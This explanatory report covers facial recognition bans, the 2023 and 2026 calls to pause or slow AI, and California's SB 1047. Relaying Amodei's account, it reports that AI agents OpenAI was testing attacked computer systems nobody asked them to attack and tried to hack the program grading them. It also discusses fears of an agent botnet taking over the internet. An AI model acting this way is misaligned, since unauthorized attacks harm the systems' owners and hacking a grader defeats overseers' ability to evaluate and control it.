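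Accuracy still matters to anyone police might arrest by mistake. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports on a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no other evidence. The argument against fixing bias is convincing for the march, where being identified is itself the harm, but much less so for a fraud investigation, where police have a legitimate reason to find one person and the main danger is identifying the wrong one.

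### Facial recognition as plutonium

Stark (2019), then a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* that greater accuracy could never make facial recognition acceptable. He compares it to plutonium, which is toxic because of its structure, whatever its handlers intend, and has only a few specialized uses, such as powering space probes. Facial recognition reduces faces to numbers that software can compare and rank, which Stark sees as a continuation of older methods of sorting people into races. He therefore considers even a system that mapped every face perfectly "irredeemably discriminatory". He wants governments to ban the technology "for almost all practical purposes", with a possible exception for devices that help people with impaired vision.

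Stark's step from turning faces into numbers to racism is open to question. A phone that recognizes its owner does not assign anyone to a race, and fingerprint matching also turns part of the body into numbers. Stark could reply that people see race in faces and not in fingerprints, so institutions will use a face database according to their existing prejudices. But that is a prediction about how institutions will behave, and better institutions could in principle prove it wrong.

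Stark also draws on a more practical argument by Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who called for a total ban in 2018. People cannot leave their faces at home or easily change them. Governments already hold large collections of named photographs, such as those on driver's licenses, and cameras are cheap and widespread. A government could therefore start tracking people in public without asking them for anything new. The argument applies even if the software is not racist, and it gets stronger as the software improves.

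### The case for regulated use

Detectives who have a suspect's picture but no name have always had to ask whether anyone recognizes the face, and witnesses make mistakes, as software does. Facial recognition software can supply a lead that officers then check against other evidence. ABA Journal describes a sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, that searches about 300,000 mugshots under a written policy that limits when investigators may do so. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a lobbying group, calls for use that is "bounded, accurate and nondiscriminatory".

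The case for using facial recognition is stronger at borders, where travelers already have to prove who they are and the software compares each face with one passport photograph. If it wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, an impostor will almost never get through by chance. At the same error rate, a search of 250 million photographs would return about 250 false matches.

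Supporters and opponents of regulated use disagree mainly about whether governments will keep to the limits. Events since 2019 give critics good reason to doubt that they will, although police have evaded bans as well as rules.

### Bans, sales pauses and exceptions

In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, 2019). Berkeley and Oakland followed that year. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but none in 2022 or the first half of 2023.

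City bans still allowed private businesses to use facial recognition and police to receive tips from them, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). The Washington Post found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police made at least five such requests and got no matches.

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. The same month, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and it later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft also said that month that it would not sell to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. Other vendors, including Clearview AI, kept selling to police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview that year under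 Illinois privacy law for collecting billions of pictures from the web. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell its main product to private companies in the United States, but it could still supply most police forces.

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited several uses since February 2025. Nobody may build a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, and employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions from faces except for medical or safety reasons. The act also bars police from identifying people in public places in real time, with exceptions for:

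- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
- locating suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and a country must pass its own law before its police can rely on the exceptions. The ban does not cover border checkpoints or later searches of recorded footage, which the act regulates as high-risk. The European Parliament had voted in 2023 for a ban on real-time use without these exceptions, but national governments wanted them.

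Several bans in the United States have weakened. Vermont added an exception in 2021 for investigating child sex crimes. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Virginia replaced its ban with a law that still forbids real-time surveillance and bars police from using a match as probable cause for a warrant. San Francisco has kept its ban, although voters loosened the city's other surveillance rules in 2024.

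The New Orleans City Council banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then voted 4 to 2 in July 2022 to allow it in investigations of violent crimes, POLICE Magazine (2022) reported. A follow-up ordinance would have required a judge to approve each request. According to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the council removed that requirement because criminal court judges said they did not yet understand the technology well enough.

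The city's police then did more than the rules that passed allowed. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes Project NOLA, a private network of about 5,000 cameras, some of which can alert officers when someone on a watch list walks past. The police chief said in 2025 that the department had paused the alerts, and the council declined to legalize them. Emails show that officers were still sending photographs of suspects to the network that November. When a researcher complained, the department replied that this did not count as using facial recognition.

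### From the airport to the street

Local bans do not bind federal agents. Minneapolis banned its police from using facial recognition in 2021, but in early 2026 federal immigration agents scanned people's faces there with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, during a large enforcement campaign. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes a government document on how the app works. An agent photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which the government also uses to check airport passengers. If that finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints. People cannot decline, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those of citizens and of people it could not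 match.

Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that ICE has a similar app for local police who make immigration arrests on its behalf, under a program that includes about 1,300 police agencies. The app compares a face with more than 250 million government records, then shows the officer either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The Department of Homeland Security says its methods are constitutional and respect privacy, but its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, has acknowledged using facial recognition on protesters. According to Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026), ICE was also linking data across its enforcement systems by October 2026.

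Hartzog and Selinger feared this kind of expansion. Checking travelers' faces at airports was one of the easiest uses to defend, and the same system now helps agents identify people who were not traveling.

Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that Black migrants face two problems, because the software is less reliable on darker skin and agents scan Black people more often. They say that developers train these systems on data that is more than 80 percent light-skinned. That figure resembles what Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2017 in two test collections, but those collections are poor evidence about the training data of current products. The argument about unequal scanning does not depend on the figure, and better software would not make the scanning more equal.

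### Who would accept rules

Some critics would accept regulated use. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has published a proposal by her and three other researchers for a federal office modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. The office would sort facial recognition technologies into categories, which leaves room to approve some. In New Orleans, critics asked for audit logs, a way to appeal, minimum confidence levels for matches and limits on use at protests, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*.

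Critics of Virginia's accuracy standard wanted a warrant requirement. A judge can review a request to search for a match to one suspect's photograph, but a request to scan everyone who walks past a camera can't name those people in advance. Someone who would be satisfied with warrants can therefore accept many photo searches and still want live scanning banned.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes government use of facial recognition under any conditions and describes the harms as "inseparable" from that use. It would let private companies use the technology with people's opt-in consent. Stark also opposes police use under any conditions.

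The ACLU is harder to classify. It has campaigned for bans, and one of its lawyers, Nate Wessler, told 404 Media that lawmakers should keep ICE's app for local police "off our streets" (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). But in 2024 it settled a Detroit man's wrongful-arrest suit on terms that forbid the city's police from arresting anyone based on a face match alone. The client's case limits what a lawyer can obtain, so the settlement does not show that the ACLU would accept such rules everywhere.

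Courts may impose a similar minimum. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that police may not arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). An innocent man was jailed in the case even though, according to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy against treating a match as proof of identity.

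### A coalition without existential-risk groups

The campaigns brought together civil-liberties groups such as the ACLU, digital-rights groups such as EFF, and local and racial-justice organizations. In 2022, ten national organizations and a local group, Eye on Surveillance, urged New Orleans to strengthen its ban. ICE's apps have since drawn criticism from outside these groups, including from nine Democratic senators and Patrick Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the app for local police "a Bill of Rights disaster pretty much waiting to happen".

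These groups could work together without agreeing on what was wrong with the technology, because a ban would satisfy people worried about false arrests as well as those worried about losing their anonymity. Their lack of agreement also made them vulnerable when the software improved, because racial bias had been one of their most persuasive arguments with legislators and was the one vendors could do most to answer.

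Existential-risk groups played no visible part in these campaigns. PauseAI and Stop AI did not exist when most of the city bans passed, and the older Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Future of Life Institute had other priorities. Relations between the existential-risk groups and opponents of facial recognition later became strained, with Gebru among the critics of the 2023 call to pause AI. The two sides' demands also hardly overlap. PauseAI's proposed halt covers powerful general systems and would not affect facial recognition. Stop AI's proposed limit on training would outlaw almost any modern face-matching network, but only because the limit is so low.

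## Calls to pause AI in 2023 and 2026, and the answers they got

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of anything more powerful. Timnit Gebru, who had helped expose errors in software that analyzes faces, replied within days that the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Many of the renewed calls for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the industry, the most prominent from Anthropic's chief executive. By then some digital-rights, human-rights and environmental groups had also begun to warn that people could lose control of AI, but they did not trust the companies to decide how to respond.

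### What the 2023 letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not agree to one quickly. Labs and outside experts should use the pause to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors should check that companies follow them.

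*A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (Daily Nous, 2023) reprints the letter, whose signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They thought unelected tech leaders had no right to make that decision, and that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident of managing the risks. OpenAI had written that independent review and limits on computing power might be important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point was "now".

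Other requests were for measures that would have outlasted the pause, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research.

The proposed moratorium was narrow and conditional. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not stop other AI research or affect systems already on the market, so OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4 throughout.

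More than 2,000 people signed the letter within days, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's Yann LeCun, and that the institute introduced checks. It also reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. No leading company paused development, and Musk launched a rival AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

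### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" as part of its evidence that AI posed profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that large language models string together likely words without understanding them, reproduce the prejudices in their training text and use a great deal of energy. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, published their response, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on March 31.

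The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported that they had proposed some of these in 2021, including labeling synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted to hold builders responsible for what their products generate, which is close to the letter's request for liability. They also agreed that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers, migrants and the workers who filter disturbing material out of chatbots.

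The four authors instead demanded transparency and accountability. Companies would have to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and governments would act against exploitative labor practices. The proposed pause would have delivered none of this. A company could have stopped training for six months while still selling GPT-4 and keeping its training data secret. It could also have met the four authors' demands and gone on to train the more powerful systems the institute feared. Because the two sides wanted different concessions about different systems, a friendlier letter would probably not have won the four authors over.

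Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute's FAQ describes the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different standard, because a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The critics mainly objected that the letter ignored damage AI was already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters.

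This description of the letter was partly unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda, lost jobs and watermarking. The Future of Life Institute replied that it was also concerned about present harms such as discrimination, and that people could work on both kinds of risk. But the critics' broader claim was that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms happening now.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their analysis plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, then reported how much various risks concerned them.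 Those who read the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms such as bias. If extinction warnings distract people, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people forget discrimination, but it is weaker evidence about governments and foundations. A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. In October 2023, more than 100 organizations and experts, including the British and American union federations, complained to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that his AI Safety Summit had marginalized the workers and communities AI affected most. The summit concentrated on misuse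 of the most advanced models and loss of control over them.

That agenda supports the complaint, though it doesn't show that the same ministers would otherwise have spent the time on workplace surveillance. The European Union legislated on both subjects in 2024, when it adopted rules for hiring software and for the largest general-purpose models in the same act. Talking about extinction therefore seems to risk distracting from other subjects when somebody controls a short agenda, but it doesn't always do so.

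### Whether it was hype

The authors also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" with "human-competitive intelligence". They argued that such language exaggerates what the systems can do, encourages people to trust them too much and shifts blame from the builders to the systems. Bender added on Twitter that this language helped the companies sell their products.

The authors had a point about the systems of 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now largely agrees with them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that the models of 2023 could not act as agents "in any coherent way" and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. But the letter was mainly a warning about their successors, and the authors' skepticism about those later systems now looks mistaken.

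In November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

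AI's abilities are still uneven, but "human-competitive" is now a fair description of them in some kinds of difficult work. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its best public model did work at least as good as a professional's on 41.3 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best score a year earlier was 2.5 percent.

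A more recent skeptical argument accepts that AI will matter a great deal. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it like a separate species. They expect AI to change society over decades, leaving time to adapt, because companies and institutions adopt new technology slowly. This is a reasonable answer to forecasts of overnight mass unemployment, but a weaker answer to the fear of losing control, because a system can do damage before anybody adopts it.

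In the summer of 2026, by Amodei's account, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The agents were still being tested, so slow adoption by businesses would not have prevented the attacks. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI, fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

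The incident doesn't settle whether the agents had minds, and the question matters little to a hacked company. The authors' point about blame holds up better. Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group, the sort of language the authors thought would obscure who was responsible. OpenAI built the agents and ran the test, so a court could hold it liable without deciding what the agents wanted.

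The commercial part of the argument may also be right even where the warnings are true, because a company can benefit from keeping lawmakers' attention on a dangerous future system. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observed that OpenAI asked for regulation of AGI or of models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". The AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*, which quotes West, attributes this to companies expecting regulation and supporting some measures to head off bolder ones.

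### Whether longtermism is to blame

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities, because far more people may live then than now. The statement called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. It associated the Future of Life Institute with a vision in which enhanced humans colonize space and create trillions of digital people, and opposed letting that vision set priorities for everyone else.

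People can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism, however. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. If Hubinger is even roughly right, the expected loss is around 800 million of the eight billion people already alive, without counting future people. His number is a judgment that others dispute, but that dispute is about AI rather than the moral weight of digital people.

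Longtermism makes more difference to what AI critics are willing to trade away. If trillions of future lives are at stake, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh almost any harm to people today, such as poorly paid data workers or artists. The 2023 letter's critics had reason to distrust a political program based on that calculation. But the letter did not rely on the calculation, and its proposals would make sense to somebody who cared only about the next twenty years.

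### The industry's own calls in 2026

Existential-risk critics kept asking for a slowdown after 2023. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report that urged the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that superintelligence would take perhaps a decade to develop instead of a year.

Later that month, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

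The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on July 28, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later reached 1,171. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development, but they had asked only for the means to slow it later if necessary. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who called the race "deadly" in a personal comment published with the letter and argued that survival required coordinating to slow it.

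The next round of warnings began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger's estimate followed. On September 12, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improved its models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI incident had shown how badly agents could behave. He proposed three steps:

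- outside evaluators inside every leading company, with access like an employee's;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries with government help;
- an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei was careful to add that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

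He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Studying the models of that period to learn how to control powerful AI was, he wrote, like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He argued that current models are a much better subject, so a year or two gained now could greatly reduce the danger.

This argument is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about government. The 2023 letter had also asked for regulators, audits and the tracking of computing power, and work on those could start without a better model. Three years later, the employees' letter that Amodei signed said that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI.

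Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. But within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

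In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits were large and he believed companies could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

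David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let a company shape the rules to suit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). AI safety experts objected that the plan would still permit dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had welcomed the September calls only with reservations, although they resembled its 2023 letter. Writing for the institute when world leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed talk of pacing but thought the situation urgently required practical solutions.

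### Believing the warning, distrusting the companies

Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group known for campaigns against AI surveillance, answered Amodei within two days. In the group's *Statement* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, argued that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" to regulate themselves, but that people should believe them when they said their technology was dangerous. Greer called unregulated AI an existential threat to human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself".

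Greer's position separates the question of whether AI systems are dangerous from the question of whether the people who build them should write the rules. The hype argument had tended to combine the two. A company's financial motives are a good reason to keep it from writing the law, but they are weak evidence of what its software can do. Greer wanted Congress to listen to independent researchers, civil society and affected communities, and to hold companies accountable for past and future harm.

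She also insisted that new rules should not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies, a position that could divide her from many existential-risk critics. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies or switch them all off. People who fear losing control of AI will therefore want to restrict publishing the most capable models, while those who mainly fear corporate power will see published models as protection from it.

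Food & Water Watch came closer to the existential-risk position. The group campaigns for safe food, clean water and a livable climate, and already opposed data centers on those grounds. In its September petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it told supporters that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 percent. It quoted Altman and Amodei on the danger, then accused "the exact same people" of recklessly developing AI and fighting laws to control it. Schlosberg and Jones (2026) continued the argument for the group on November 13 in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI*, describing threats to the economy, democracy and the planet.

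The petition supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The group says the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and reviews in place. A cabinet-level agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

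The bill thus combines a prohibition with a conditional moratorium, and much depends on the boundary between them. The petition describes the prohibited systems as those that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That definition would cover systems already on sale if matching people at a few difficult tasks were enough, but might cover only future systems if they had to match people at everything. A supporter worried about extinction could accept either reading, but a company would want to know which one applied.

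Other progressives changed their emphasis too. One writer in Common Dreams had understood the possibility of extinction "in the abstract" until the cybersecurity incidents made it concrete, and now wants democratic control of advanced AI to be a central progressive demand, alongside concerns about jobs, children and autonomous weapons. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that some members of Congress answered Amodei's September essay by asking for both a superintelligence ban and liability laws.

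Some consumer advocates were already willing to halt AI in 2023, so the shift since then is easy to overstate. A few weeks after the first pause letter, Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, called for a moratorium on developing and deploying advanced AI, according to Wilkins, in *Dangerous Technology*. In 2026, more consumer groups took up the demand, and several now gave human extinction as a reason.

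### A moratorium for both kinds of harm

On September 29, 2026, more than 60 civil-society organizations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on "frontier AI", which they defined as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The organizations come from several continents and describe their work as covering digital and labor rights, racial and gender justice, education, the environment and civil liberties. *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), published by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed, includes the full text.

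The signatories cite experts who warn of an existential threat to humanity, then list fraud, surveillance, weapons, lost entry-level jobs and concentrated wealth as harms AI is already causing. Their moratorium would end when governments and companies met five conditions. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models before release, checking, among other things, that people could contain them and shut them down. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents, failed tests and their spending on safety. They would also have to prevent human-rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for executives. Governments would have to prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control and impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

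This moratorium includes much of what the 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement found missing from the first pause letter. That letter left products already on sale alone, whereas the moratorium covers deployment and sale as well as development. It also asks for disclosure and makes executives personally liable. Critics concerned with existential risk get a halt to development and a ban on uncontrollable systems. Neither side has to agree that the other's concern matters more.

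The signatories even agree with Amodei to some extent. They want to prohibit AI from improving itself so quickly that people could no longer contain it, and his speed limit is meant to prevent something similar. But they disagree about whether to keep training new models in the meantime, as Amodei would.

| Call | What it would stop or slow | When that would end |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months spent on safety rules |
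| AI company employees, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it asks for tools to slow development | Not applicable |
| Amodei, November 2026 | AI's role in building its successors, with training allowed to continue | After a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each much stronger model |
| Civil-society organizations, September 2026 | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier AI | When five conditions are met |
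| Sanders and Casar's bill, as Food & Water Watch describes it | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI development | Never for superintelligence; for the rest, when a new regulator is ready |

Mitchell's complaint about "more powerful than GPT4" applies even more to the civil-society statement's definition, which is based on the potential for severe harm, because somebody would have to judge that potential model by model. The statement's shutdown condition is hard to reconcile with Greer's defense of open-source models. Signing a joint statement is easy, so the signatures are only modest evidence that labor-rights and digital-rights groups would insist on all five conditions if a government offered them two or three.

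### Those who kept to power and existing law

Some critics were unmoved by the warnings. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were burning through investors' money. Wimbish and Dayen also asked why lawmakers should panic when they could use existing laws. Critics in 2023 thought that companies gained from frightening talk because it made their products seem powerful, whereas Wimbish and Dayen suspect that it gives companies an excuse to spend less. Both explanations are plausible, but together they could account for almost anything a company said, so neither helps much in judging whether the danger is real.

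Their advice to use existing laws is stronger. Regulators can enforce consumer protection and competition law now, while a new agency would take time to create. Luccioni and LaCroix also favor using existing law. But these laws work best after a company has harmed or deceived somebody, which would be too late if an accident killed everyone.

The AI Now Institute has long held that the main problem is who controls AI. In *A Roadmap for Action*, it urges campaigners to make AI "a fight about power, not progress" and to connect it with working people's economic interests. By that standard, Amodei's proposals would change little. Evaluators inside Anthropic might make its models safer, but Anthropic would still own them, and a rule about the pace of research would not return any money to the people whose writing trained the models. Franzen, a technology journalist, objects on related grounds,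 fearing people who use AI to oppress or kill others more than AI acting on its own.

Unions are harder to classify. They objected in 2023 when the British summit left workers out, and most of their contract demands still concern staffing, pay and consent. But in March, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. A slowdown would not satisfy an actor who wants to be paid for a replica, but it would be useful to the actor's union, whose contract runs until 2030 regardless of what the companies release before then.

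## California's AI safety and workplace bills, 2024 to 2026

SAG-AFTRA had sided with existential-risk critics before, in September 2024, when it asked California's governor to sign a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. California is a good place to look for deals between different groups because its legislative committees publish lists of each bill's supporters and opponents. Between 2024 and 2026, the legislature passed major bills for both existential-risk and labor critics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the main bill each side wanted, then signed a narrower one a year later.

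### What SB 1047 asked of developers

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about ten times as many as Wiener thought anyone had yet used. Under an early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed that spring, a developer would have had to decide before training such a model whether it could rule out the model having "hazardous capabilities". These included the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological or nuclear weapon, or do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. They also included the ability of the model itself to do that much damage through conduct that would be criminal in a person.

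The committee expected most developers to be unable to rule these out in advance. Such a developer could still train the model, but first it had to secure the model against theft, write a testing plan and build a way to shut down every copy. It would run the tests after training and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

Industry groups called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model before training it. The committee replied that the bill required developers only to determine whether they could vouch for a model's safety, and let them train it either way. The committee read the text correctly. SB 1047 set terms for building large models and banned the release of any that remained too dangerous, but it did not pause development.

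Wiener made several concessions to get the bill passed. At a June hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), he accepted amendments that removed an exemption for models judged safe and a duty to follow "covered guidance", a vague category that included industry best practices. Fortune (2024) reported that he amended the bill again in August in response to criticism from technology companies, but did not concede everything they wanted. The final text dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, leaving a smaller board, and removed the threat of perjury charges against developers.

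The remaining provisions still required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In late August the Assembly passed the bill, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9.

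### Who backed it, and why

The three groups that sponsored SB 1047 did not all want the same thing. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group concerned with human extinction, told the Judiciary Committee there were warning signs that the next generation of models could be dangerous. Encode Justice, a youth-led group, stressed testing before release and monitoring afterward.

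The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was worried about corporate power and objected that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller firms needed. The bill therefore included rules against price discrimination and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. When the Senate first passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) opened its announcement with CalCompute and looked forward to technology that would benefit the public as well as a few companies.

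The committee listed 41 supporters of the bill, including the Future of Life Institute, which thought it too weak. The institute wanted to remove the $500 million thresholds, arguing that a developer could hardly predict the cost of an attack during testing. Most of the other supporters were AI safety groups, technology firms and investors. The only union was a district council of the Iron Workers, and the list didn't include its reasons.

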